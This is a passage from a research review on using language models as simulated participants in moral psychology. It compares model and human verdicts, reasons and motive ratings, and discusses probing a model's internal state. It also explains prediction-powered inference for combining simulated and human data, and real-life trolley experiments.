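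Judging a person who has done several things adds a further step, because the acts have to be weighed together. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose which of two people was morally better. At first each person had done one act, from a set of 229. Later each had done two, in 160 combinations. From 29,134 choices they calculated Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a lead of *D* points corresponds to being chosen with probability

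$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

If a model simply added acts up, the ratings of the single acts would predict the rating of the pair. They did so fairly well, explaining 73% of the variation. The main departure from adding was that extreme acts counted for more in a pair than alone. A person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong was rated 35 points higher than a person with two minor virtues, although the single-act ratings had nearly the same sum. By the formula, the first person would be chosen over the second about 55% of the time. This bias is small, but it appeared in all ten models.

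It's not clear that people share this pattern. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a large good deed made up for a wrong only slightly better than a small one did. In their own comparison, 25 participants were divided on five contrasts between someone with an extreme virtue plus a minor wrong and someone with two minor virtues. All ten models favored the same person on each contrast. The models combine acts consistently, but they again lack the disagreement that people show.

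### Older and current models

Larger models often reproduce human results better. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which reran nine experiments from operations management, the largest Qwen 2.5 model replicated seven and a much smaller one replicated three. Updating to a newer version helps less reliably. In the Moral Machine comparison by bin Ahmad and Takemoto, the update from Claude 3 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet brought the model closer to people, while the same update moved Claude Haiku further away. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favored passengers, and the next favored pedestrians just as strongly. A researcher who validates a simulation on one version therefore can't assume it will work on the next.

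The evidence suggests that models released up to early 2025 respond in the right direction, but usually too strongly, to changes that make an outcome plainly better or worse. They are much less reliable when the change is in how a harm comes about, or when the effect of one factor depends on another.

The evidence on current models is thinner. They respond to added context in the same general direction as people and combine acts in a predictable way, but the human samples of 132 and 25 people are too small to show whether the models' responses are the right size. Neither study repeated the older experiments on side effects, consent or the motion detector, so it is uncertain whether the models of 2026 still make GPT-4's mistakes on them.

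## Comparing the reasons and motives behind matching verdicts

Controlled experiments show some of what a verdict depends on, one factor at a time. Several studies from 2026 examine this more directly by asking people and models to give reasons for a verdict or to rate the motives of the person they are judging. People and models often reach the same verdict but give different reasons or rate the motives differently.

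The grounds of a verdict are the features of the case that the verdict depends on. Suppose one judge condemns an act only if it breaks a promise, and another only if it hurts someone. Both condemn a man who promises not to read his sister's diary, reads it anyway and upsets her. If she never finds out, only the judge who cares about promises condemns him.

Suppose one judge condemns acts that break a promise and another condemns acts that hurt someone. Of 100 acts, 45 do both, 50 do neither, and 5 do just one, so the judges agree on 95. In another collection, where half the acts do just one, they agree on only 50%, although neither judge has changed. Their rate of agreement is the share of acts in which both features are present or both are absent, so the difference in their grounds matters to anyone who wants to predict verdicts on unrated cases.

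### Reasons given for 500 verdicts

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts and reasons from people and seven models. They chose 500 short cases from ETHICS, a standard collection for testing language models, taking 100 from each of its five parts. Three annotators judged each case, drawn from a pool of five with a broadly Central European background.

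The three leading commercial models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority human verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of cases, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (88.1%).

In three of the five parts, people and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. When they judged an everyday act wrong, they picked one or more of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. When they judged a claim about what someone is owed, they chose between answers such as "deserved" and "not deserved". The figures below are shares of all the reasons each group chose:

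| Cases | Reason | Annotators | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday acts | Harm | 41.3% | 34.7% |
| Everyday acts | Respect | 18.4% | 25.7% |
| Claims about what is owed | Deserved | 52.0% | 44.0% |
| Claims about what is owed | Not deserved | 37.3% | 46.0% |

The largest shift concerned excuses for not doing one's duty. Annotators most often marked the excuse as irrelevant to the duty (37.9%), while the commercial models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). Annotators could also pick principles for these cases, and they most often chose promise-keeping (26.9%). The models chose it much less often and chose harm, respect and justice more often.

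In one case, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says he doesn't have to because he stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators marked it irrelevant, since stealing a car doesn't cancel the toll. The models all marked it morally wrong, which describes the theft better than the excuse. If the driver had borrowed the car, a judge who looked for relevance would still reject the excuse, but a judge who responded only to the theft would have no reason to reject it.

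These shares cover all cases, including those where the verdicts differed. But for excuses, the commercial models differed from the majority verdict in only 6% to 12% of cases. The gap in "morally wrong" must be at least 19 points, because annotators chose it less often than "irrelevant". Differing verdicts therefore probably explain only part of the shift.

People's reasons also differ from each other. For principles, Machidon and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard overlap, the number of principles that two judges both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose:

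$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one person picks harm and respect and another picks harm and truthfulness, they share one of the three principles picked, so *J* is 0.33. On everyday acts, the annotators' average overlap was 0.42 with each other and 0.35 with the models. On excuses, it was 0.27 with each other and 0.24 with the models. A model's reasons therefore resemble a given person's almost as much as another person's do.

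The commercial models' reasons overlapped far more with each other (0.69 and 0.48), so a sample of such models would lean in one direction and show too little variety. The size of the lean is less certain, because another five annotators might have chosen somewhat different reasons.

Claude and Gemini agreed with the majority verdict almost equally often (88.9% and 88.7%), but Gemini's reasons were considerably further from the annotators' reasons than Claude's were.

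A stated reason may also not be the one that produced the verdict. A model could choose "morally wrong" because those words often accompany a rejection, whatever led it to reject the excuse. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, found that 33 of the 69 evaluations it surveyed asked models to justify their verdicts, but none tested whether the verdicts depended on those justifications. Changing the stolen car to a borrowed one would be such a test. The same doubt applies to the human participants, because their explanations are also self-reports.

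### A whistleblower's character and motives

People consider motives when they judge a person. In Wu and Dreher's experiment, a physician either reports or ignores a colleague's fraudulent billing. The five models rated the physician on 16 character traits, such as honesty and loyalty, and on 12 statements about motives, such as "Dr Bauer wanted to help others". Each model simulated 200 respondents for each version of the story.

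Wu and Dreher compared these ratings with published ratings from two groups of people. One group of 125 read about the fraud as a recent event on their own team, and the other, of 742, read that they had heard about it some time later.

Most of the models reproduced people's ranking of the physician's character. Reporting the fraud was better than silence, and telling the hospital or the regulator was usually better than telling a newspaper. The motives did not match as well. The next table shows how much average ratings changed, on a six-point scale, when the physician reported the fraud instead of keeping silent. The human figures come from the group of 125:

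| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | -0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanted to benefit personally | -0.80 | -3.07 to -0.31 |
| Wanted to harm others | +0.66 | -0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of the physician who reported the fraud, but they did not think the physician was trying harder to help anyone. Every model gave this physician clearly higher ratings for trying to help. Shifting or rescaling the models' ratings cannot remove this rise without also erasing all the other differences in those ratings.

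The average change for people is near zero because small changes in opposite directions cancel out. Compared with staying silent, telling the hospital raised the rating for wanting to help by 0.14 points and telling the regulator raised it by 0.29, but going to a newspaper lowered it by 0.44. In a group of 125, the true average change could be anywhere from -0.50 to 0.48, so the smallest increase among the models is only just outside that range. The result is much firmer in the larger group, whose published averages show a change of -0.08 for people and increases of 1.49 to 3.38 for the models.

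Llama-3.1-8B gave the silent physician and the one who went to the newspaper almost the same character rating, but it did better on this motive. In the version matched to the group of 125, it was the only model to rate the physician who went to the newspaper as less eager to help than the silent one, as people did. A researcher who chose a model by its character ratings could easily have rejected the model closest to people on helpfulness.

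People also suspected more hostility than the models did. The group of 125 gave the physician who went to the newspaper an average rating of 3.68 for wanting to harm others, while the models' averages ranged from 1.32 to 2.63. Someone who used these models to study why the public suspects whistleblowers of bad motives would find much less suspicion than people reported.

Wu and Dreher also examined how the motive ratings were related to the character ratings. They fitted

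$$\text{character} = a + b_1\,\text{duty} + b_2\,\text{help} + b_3\,\text{self-interest} + b_4\,\text{harm}$$

with adjustments for the version of the story and the group of respondents. Among people, *b*₄ was between -0.13 and -0.15, so a physician rated four points higher on wanting to harm others would be rated nearly 0.6 points lower on character. In the models, *b*₄ ranged from -0.07 to 0.01, which implies a drop of at most about 0.3 points. The difference from people was statistically significant for four of the five models.

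These coefficients describe ratings given together, so they don't show that anyone judged character by first working out the motive. Many of the models' ratings were also at the end of the scale, which can distort coefficients.

### Checking whether a model hides the motives it infers

The models may have hardly registered any hostility in the story, or they may have registered it but not reported it because post-training discourages them from accusing someone who has exposed a fraud. Ratings can't distinguish these possibilities, so Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, examined the internal state of Gemma 4 12B, a Google model whose inner workings outsiders can inspect.

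As a model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. A linear probe is a formula that estimates from such a list whether a particular piece of information is present. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and adds a constant:

$$s = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{z} + b$$

Here **z** is the list of numbers after standardization, **w** holds the weights, and a higher *s* means the information is more likely to be present. Schramowski and colleagues had used a similar idea to look for a moral direction inside BERT, but a probe learns its weights from labelled examples.

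Wu and Shi based their examples on 70 everyday events, each with four possible motives. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. Depending on the version, he believes in following rules, worries about the dog, wants the tenant's larger flat, or wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument. Because the act is the same in every version, a probe can't identify the motive from it. Wu and Shi trained one probe for each motive and tested it on events left out of its training data.

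They then gave Gemma the story of the physician and stopped just before it produced a rating. At that point they recorded the probe's reading and the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6, which give the model's average answer. To compare the two, they put both on a common scale:

$$\text{index} = \frac{x - x_0}{x_1 - x_0}$$

Here *x* is the reading for the physician, *x*₁ the average for texts that state the motive, and *x*₀ the average for texts that state its opposite. They treated duty as the opposite of harming others, and helping others as the opposite of self-interest. If the model were hiding a motive, its answer would have a lower index than its internal state.

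Wu and Shi registered the comparison in advance and ran it with 200 new simulated respondents per version. The registered test covered the two versions in which the physician reports the fraud to the hospital or to the regulator:

| Motive | Hospital, internal | Hospital, answer | Regulator, internal | Regulator, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
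| Self-interest | -0.11 | -0.15 | -0.15 | -0.17 |
| Harming others | 0.10 | -0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and harm, the indexes for Gemma's answers and internal readings were both low and did not differ significantly, so there was no sign of a concealed suspicion. For duty and helping others, the answers were well above the internal readings. Gemma endorsed duty more strongly for the physician, whose motive the story never mentions, than for characters whose texts state that they acted from duty. This comparison uses only the answers, so it doesn't depend on the probes.

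The evidence that nothing was hidden is stronger for harm than for self-interest. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the physician a grudge against the colleague, the internal index for harm rose by 0.24 and the answer rose by 0.20. When they added a rivalry over a job, the answer for self-interest rose by 0.50, but the internal index rose by only 0.03. The self-interest probe may therefore miss motives that a story only implies, and in the original story any selfish motive would have to be implied.

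The finding that Gemma overstates good motives also assumes that the relation between internal state and answer is a straight line between the two points that the common scale fixes. If the relation curves, a gap between the two indexes could appear without any exaggeration in the answer. Wu and Shi got the same result for the good motives when they placed the zero point in two other ways, but that doesn't rule out a curve.

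They also changed the internal state directly, by adding a multiple of the difference between two averages:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harm}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{duty}})$$

**h** is the model's internal state just before the answer, represented as a list of numbers, and each **μ** is the average state for texts that state that motive. At an α of 0.88, Gemma's ratings for harm matched people's on average, but the same change raised its ratings for helping others, which were already too high. To reduce the ratings for duty, Wu and Shi again shifted the internal state from duty toward harm, but used averages from prompts that asked about duty. The duty rating barely moved until α reached about 0.8 and then fell steeply, so its relationship to α may well be nonlinear.

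Shifts along the difference between averages worked, rather than shifts along the probe's own weights. In an earlier test, shifts along the harm probe's weights either had almost no effect or stopped the model from answering with a digit. The probe can therefore detect information about hostility without showing how Gemma uses it.

A test with free answers supports the idea that the hostility was mostly absent. In an earlier study, 201 people explained why an insurance employee reported, or kept quiet about, colleagues who gave customers misleading advice. Depending on the version, 8.5% to 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with 0% to 1% of Gemma's answers. When Wu and Shi gave the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to 55% to 93%. When they added a sentence about moving an armchair, it was 0% to 7%. Gemma seems to mention hostility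 mainly when the text gives a reason for it, while some people suspect it without one.

These findings all concern whistleblowing, and Gemma is the only model whose internal workings Wu and Shi examined. They found similar ratings in four newer Claude models from 2026, including Opus 5.5. When the physician reported the fraud, these models rated the wish to help 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, and the wish to harm 0.08 to 1.71 points lower. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether these ratings arise in the same way as Gemma's.

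### Finding the features that matter

The story of the physician describes little besides the fraud and the response to it. Real situations also contain morally irrelevant details, and someone judging them has to notice which details matter before weighing them. Snoswell and colleagues examined 69 evaluations and found only one that gave a model raw information to sort through.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested this skill in two experiments. Six models and a group of lay people listed the morally relevant features of a case, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of responses without being professional ethicists themselves. From these comparisons, the researchers calculated a score β for each model, where its chance of beating the lay response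 is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}}$$

The first experiment used 12 published cases, which mostly make the relevant features obvious. Four of the six models identified those features better than lay people did. GPT-4o did best, with a β of 0.33, or a 58% chance of winning a comparison.

For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 cases from an unpublished collection. They removed morally loaded language and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. A new group of lay people responded to these cases, as did professional philosophers. Three models were now worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features:

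| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The philosophers did not differ clearly from lay people either. On the new cases, no model was clearly worse than lay people at explaining why its chosen features mattered or at drawing a conclusion from them. The models were weaker at finding the features, and Claude and Gemini were also weaker at weighting them.

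The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because, for each case, the researchers picked the best of several human responses but used each model's first response. The human figure therefore represents good lay answers rather than typical ones. The researchers selected the philosophers' responses in a similar way, but judges without philosophical training may not have rewarded what philosophers do better.

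Hiding the features may be only one reason the models did worse. The new cases were also unfamiliar to them, and different people wrote and judged the responses. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for current ones.

The result matters most for simulated participants in studies with long, realistic material. A one-sentence scenario about stealing from a wallet has few relevant details to find, so a model could do well on it and still miss what people notice in a two-page case history.

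### When shared reasons are unnecessary

A researcher who only wants to predict how people will rate an act can argue that a model's reasons don't matter. Kilov and colleagues criticize tests that reward models for matching human verdicts, noting that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions, including their mistakes, would not be competent at mathematics. But a simulated participant is meant to reproduce people's mistakes, so the comparison also supports using models for prediction.

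There is also evidence that language models can predict experimental results. GPT-4 forecast the effects of unpublished experiments well, and its accuracy could be tested without showing that it shared the participants' reasons. Wu and Dreher accept that models may predict some average responses without being equivalent to human psychology. All five of the models they tested would have given the right answer if a researcher had only wanted to know whether reporting fraud improves a physician's reputation.

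The reply holds when the researcher needs only the verdict and the features that lead to it occur together in the new cases much as they did in the cases already checked. A pilot study that needs one plainly immoral act meets both conditions. Researchers can test the second condition by collecting human ratings for a few cases in which the likely reasons for a verdict don't occur together, such as a broken promise that hurts nobody.

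The reply fails when a study measures the motives themselves, as in research on why people distrust whistleblowers. It may also fail when an experiment changes a motive to see how the verdict changes. People already suspect some hostility in the physician, while Gemma registers very little, so adding a grudge builds on a different starting point in each. The human participants never read the version with the grudge, so it is unknown whether it would change their ratings as much as it changed Gemma's.

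## Combining simulated ratings with a human sample

A researcher who wants an average rating over many scenarios can have a model rate all of them and people rate a random sample, then use the sample to correct the model's average. The better the model predicts people's answers, the more human data this saves. This statistical method is a partial answer to critics of simulated participants, who object that checking a model on each new set of cases takes human data, which researchers could simply use instead.

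### Why people may be indispensable

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, grant that a model might reproduce the average opinion of some population. But they argue that when a model gives a surprising verdict on a scenario nobody has rated, researchers can't interpret it without asking people. People might agree with the verdict, or the model might have reacted to a detail they would ignore, or the scenario might be too unlike its training text. This is a problem for simulation because researchers would learn the most from surprising verdicts.

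They accept that a model's answers can be weak evidence. If GPT-4 calls controlled forest burns morally good, that is a little reassurance that some people would too. But many sources of information can shift a belief slightly without counting as scientific data.

Their other main reason is that moral opinion changes, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s. Even a very accurate model describes past opinion, because its training data ends at a cutoff date.

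They also argue that none of the three uses Dillion and colleagues proposed replaces people. Thinking up hypotheses never involved participants, and checking a model's answers against people's requires people. They expect models used for piloting to read too well to be confused where people are.

Hullman and colleagues favor combining simulated ratings with human data, but they ask whether researchers who had enough human data to measure a model's bias reliably would still need the model. Harding and colleagues don't claim that the human data would be enough on their own in that case.

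### Correcting the model's average

Suppose a researcher wants to know how harshly people judge workplace misconduct in general, and has 1,000 scenarios about it. A model rates all of them, and people rate a random subset. The researcher then adds the average human-minus-model difference on the subset to the model's overall average:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

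Here *f* is the model's rating of a scenario, *y* is the human item mean, *N* is the number of scenarios the model rated and *n* is the number people rated. If the model's ratings are too high by 0.6 on average, the second term subtracts about 0.6. The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, because the random subset measures its average error.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for machine-learning predictions of any kind. In one test, the method required 189 images classified by people, instead of 449, to establish that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces the formula to survey statistics of the 1970s, a connection Angelopoulos and colleagues also acknowledge.

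In 2025, David Broska, Michael Howes and Austin van Loon applied the method to simulated participants and called the result a mixed-subjects design. In their version, the model predicts individual people's answers rather than item means.

The standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate tends to land from the true value, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_d^2}{n} + \frac{s_f^2}{N}}$$

where *s_d* is the standard deviation of the human-minus-model differences and *s_f* is that of the model's ratings.

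Say the model's 1,000 ratings have a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. People rate 100 of the scenarios, and the differences have a mean of -0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The corrected mean is 2.4 - 0.6 = 1.8, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.0^2}{100} + \frac{1.2^2}{1000}} \approx 0.107$$

If the 100 human item means have a standard deviation of 1.5, using them alone gives a standard error of 0.15. Adding the model's ratings lowers it to 0.107. Without the model, people would have to rate about 197 scenarios to reach the same standard error, or about 97 more.

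The formula strictly applies to two separate samples. When the 100 scenarios are among the 1,000, the standard error is 0.106, which is almost the same. If the researcher cares only about these 1,000 scenarios, not a wider class they represent, the standard error drops to 0.095, compared with 0.142 for human ratings alone.

The method corrects only the average. If a researcher subtracts 0.6 from the model's rating of a single scenario that people haven't rated, the typical error is still about one point, so the method is little help in finding two equally bad acts.

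Leaving out the correction is risky even when a model is usually right. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. With those labels left uncorrected in a regression, the estimate was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

### How good the predictions have to be

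A bad model can make the estimate worse. If the model's ratings in the example were unrelated to people's, the differences would have a standard deviation of 1.92. The standard error would rise to 0.196, which is higher than it would be using the human ratings alone.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

The bars are averages over the *n* human-rated scenarios or the *N* model-rated ones. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human ratings, and with λ = 1 it is the same as before. The researcher chooses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. For a useless model, this λ is close to 0.

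With the best λ, and far more model ratings than human ones, *n* human-rated cases are worth about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the model's ratings and people's:

| Correlation | What 100 human-rated cases are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.95 | 1,026 |

The human subset corrects errors of level and λ corrects errors of scale, so it is not a problem here that correlation misses both. GPT-4o-mini's exaggeration would therefore matter much less. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, prove a related result for researchers studying many similar questions. Once λ is tuned, using the other questions to shift and rescale a model's ratings adds nothing in large samples, though fitting a curve can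 help.

A correlation of 0.95 between simulated and human ratings would cut the number of human-rated acts needed about tenfold, but only if it holds within the collection the researcher is averaging over. GPT-4o-mini's near-perfect correlation over 30 published acts fell to 0.56 for the bad acts alone and -0.09 for the good ones. At those values, adding simulated ratings to 100 human-rated bad acts would give about the same precision as 146 human-rated bad acts, and for good acts the equivalent would be about 101. Both figures are very rough because they rest on so few acts.

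The gain is also small when the model has to predict individuals. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska and his coauthors combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, and the result was at most as precise as an estimate from 11,275 human decisions alone. For a simple average, a gain of that size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the predicted and human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues found gains of up to 14% in two large surveys, using 100 human responses.

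Better models may raise these figures, but only up to a limit, because the same person often answers the same question differently on another day and no model can predict that variation.

### Spending the human ratings differently

The worked example overstates the benefit of using the model. If each human item mean comes from 100 ratings, as in the collection by Mickelberg and colleagues, 100 scenarios take 10,000 ratings. Without a model, the researcher could instead spread those ratings over all 1,000 scenarios, ten for each. Suppose ratings of one scenario have a standard deviation of about 1.9, like those of the stolen wallet money. Each item mean would be noisy, but the overall average would have a standard error of about 0.05, half that of the combined method.

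So the critics are right about this case. A model helps more when there are too many scenarios for people to rate even once. With 100,000 scenarios, the researcher could collect one human rating for each of 10,000 and have the model rate all 100,000. But single ratings are harder to predict than item means. The numbers in the example imply that the model's ratings correlate at 0.75 with item means but only about 0.46 with single ratings. At that lower correlation, adding the model's ratings would improve precision as much as collecting roughly a quarter more human ratings.

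The best mix also depends on prices. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software that divides a budget between people and predictions. In its example, a human response costs $5, a prediction costs one cent and the budget is $5,000. The recommended split is 970 people and predictions for another 7,500 simulated participants. This is as precise as using about 1,900 people alone, but 97% of the money still goes to people. The example uses invented data in which the predictions are good, with correlations of roughly 0.64 and 0.77 with people's answers.

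### When the correction fails

The method depends on drawing the human-rated cases at random from the cases of interest. Suppose a researcher uses human ratings of 100 published scenarios to correct the model's average for 1,000 unfamiliar ones. If the model's ratings average 0.6 points too high on the published scenarios but 1.6 points too high on the unfamiliar ones, the corrected average will still be one point too high. That is more than nine standard errors, and the researcher couldn't detect it from the output.

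Angelopoulos and colleagues also assume that the predictions are independent of the human data. A researcher who puts example ratings in the prompt, or tries several prompts and keeps the best, should therefore use scenarios outside the human-rated subset to do so. Otherwise the model's errors will be smaller on the subset than on other scenarios.

The choice of raters matters as much as the choice of scenarios. If students supply the human ratings, the correction moves the model toward students' opinions. Researchers can reweight the sample if they know how it differs from the public. Old ratings similarly correct the model toward what people used to think. The method can reduce the number of human ratings a study needs, but each new question still needs some, so it doesn't overturn the conclusion of Harding and colleagues.

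A valid method can still mislead in a single study. Van Loon and Kanopka give another example with invented data, in which the true effect is 0.3. The 200 human participants alone give an estimate of 0.50 (standard error 0.133), and adding 1,000 simulated participants changes it to 0.18 (standard error 0.096). The combined estimate is more precise and closer to the truth, but its confidence interval narrowly includes zero, so the researcher would miss an effect that they would have detected with the human data alone.

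### Uses that need less validation

Spotting unclear items is probably the safest use of models in studies where people still supply the final data, because after a false alarm the researcher only has to reread the sentence. Harding and colleagues doubted that models could do this, but GPT-5 predicted well which scenarios people would find confusing, though GPT-3.5 did not.

Using a model to choose which hypotheses to test is riskier. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 reproduced 73% of people's main effects, but also produced significant effects in 68% of the cases where people had shown none. If a model with these rates screened 100 hypotheses, of which 10 were true, about 7 true hypotheses and 61 false ones would pass. Only about 11% of those that passed would be true, barely more than the 10% before screening.

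Ranking hypotheses by the size of the simulated effect could work better, given how well GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results of unpublished experiments, but small effects remain a problem. Hullman and colleagues describe work by Manning and colleagues in which simulations got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both failures were among the smaller effects. Hullman and colleagues also suggest simulating published studies to decide which ones to repeat with people first.

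Some uses don't require the model to be right about people. In the blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman suggests having a model generate made-up datasets under different assumptions, including odd but plausible ones. A researcher can then check whether a planned analysis works on these datasets before recruiting anyone.

### Reporting simulated data

Since results can depend on the prompt and settings, readers need to know what the researchers chose. Besides the settings tested in the 252 simulations, Cummins lists several other choices:

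- whether anyone had trained the model further for the task
- any limits on which tokens the program could pick
- background information in the prompt, such as definitions of what a questionnaire measures
- whether the answers came from one call or many, and from one model or several
- any rescaling of the answers afterwards

*Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) proposes guidelines for establishing when a model has succeeded or failed at a research task. Hullman and colleagues want laboratories that use models for exploration to publish how they used them alongside the eventual human results. Over time, these reports would show how far researchers can trust a simulated ranking of designs.

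A study that combines human and simulated answers should also explain how the researchers chose the cases for humans to rate, and report the human-only estimate beside the combined one. Readers can then see how much precision the simulated answers added and whether they changed the conclusion.

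## What agreement shows about cases nobody has rated

Researchers can correct a model's average rating for new scenarios by having people rate a random sample of them. A researcher who uses a model alone has no such sample and has to rely on the model's agreement with people on older scenarios. How closely the model will agree with people on the new scenarios depends on what the researcher wants to predict and how the new scenarios differ from the old ones.

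### Three meanings of a right verdict

Suppose a model predicts that people would condemn diverting a trolley away from five strangers and toward the bystander's brother. The prediction could be right in three ways. People might condemn the act when they read about it in a survey. They might condemn it, or refuse to do it, if they were standing at the lever. Or they might condemn it after reflecting or learning facts the scenario leaves out.

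An ordinary survey can check only what people say about a written case, and it can do this as easily for trolley cases as for any others. Hardly anyone will ever face a real trolley case, but the prediction is about how people will answer a question, and a researcher could ask 400 people that question tomorrow.

Verdicts after reflection are the hardest to check. A researcher can give people more time or information and ask again, but the new answers show only what people say after that procedure. Some changes of mind are clearly corrections, such as when a person notices that the prisoners in a scenario were "rightfully" convicted, not "wrongfully". But someone who, after an hour with a persuasive philosopher, comes to accept pushing a man off a bridge may have thought more carefully or may just have given in.

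A simulated participant is supposed to predict the ratings people actually give, so a prediction that misses those ratings is wrong even if it matches what people would think on reflection. More reflection might, for example, bring people round to the stricter standard for consent in the models' ratings, which is closer to the usual view among philosophers.

### Staging a sacrificial choice

Researchers have to stage a choice to find out how written answers relate to behaviour. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), students first read ten written dilemmas online and rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one to save several. A week or two later, each student came to a laboratory and saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and one with a single mouse.

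The experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. In all, 192 students faced this choice, and another 83 only read a description of it and said what they would do.

Of those who read the description, 34% said they would not press the button, but only 16% of those in the laboratory didn't press it. A model that reproduced the written answers perfectly would have predicted about twice as many refusals as there were. The field's main theory would also have predicted too many. It attributes the refusal to harm one individual to an emotional reaction, which should be stronger, and so produce more refusals, when the choice is real.

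The ratings of the ten written dilemmas did not clearly predict what individual students did in the laboratory. Among the students who only read about the mice, each extra point of support for sacrifice multiplied the odds of choosing to press the button by 2.14. In the laboratory the figure was 1.35, which was not significantly different from 1, the value that would mean no link. However, students whose ratings showed more willingness to sacrifice one to save several reported less doubt and discomfort about the choice.

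Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that finding a significant link in one group but not the other does not show that the two links differ. When they analysed both groups together, the written ratings predicted choices overall, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the laboratory group, which is consistent both with no link and with a link as strong as the one among the readers. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accept that the study was too small to compare the groups in this way, but still hold that written dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

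The students may also have doubted the setup. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, they answered 55% on average. Only 12 had been certain, though, and excluding them did not change the results.

Colman, Gold and Pulford object in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the mouse experiment measured choices, not moral judgements. A student could press the button and still think that pressing it was wrong. This matters for simulated ratings because rating studies ask for judgements, and the experiment doesn't show how the students would have rated the act while standing in front of the cages.

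A later experiment used people instead of mice. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes two studies in which 794 participants could either let two people receive real, painful shocks or redirect the shock to a third person. The abstract reports that answers to written dilemmas "moderately predict" behaviour, while the lead author, Bostyn, calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Both descriptions suggest that a link exists but is limited, which the mouse experiment could not establish.

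Each participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. According to Bostyn, a person's first decision did not predict the second. The repeated choice also shows why a reflective verdict is hard to identify. Participants knew more the second time because they had seen the shocks. But the situation had also changed because some of the people in the chairs had already suffered, so the second choice wasn't simply a corrected version of the first.

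Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, recruited 301 people who had answered written trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. In the new study, the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses. People who had consistently minimized deaths in the written dilemmas were more likely to minimize the number of bonuses lost. People who had let more die by doing nothing were more likely to let more bonuses be destroyed in the same way. The evidence of consistency was weaker for people who had pulled the lever when it did no good.

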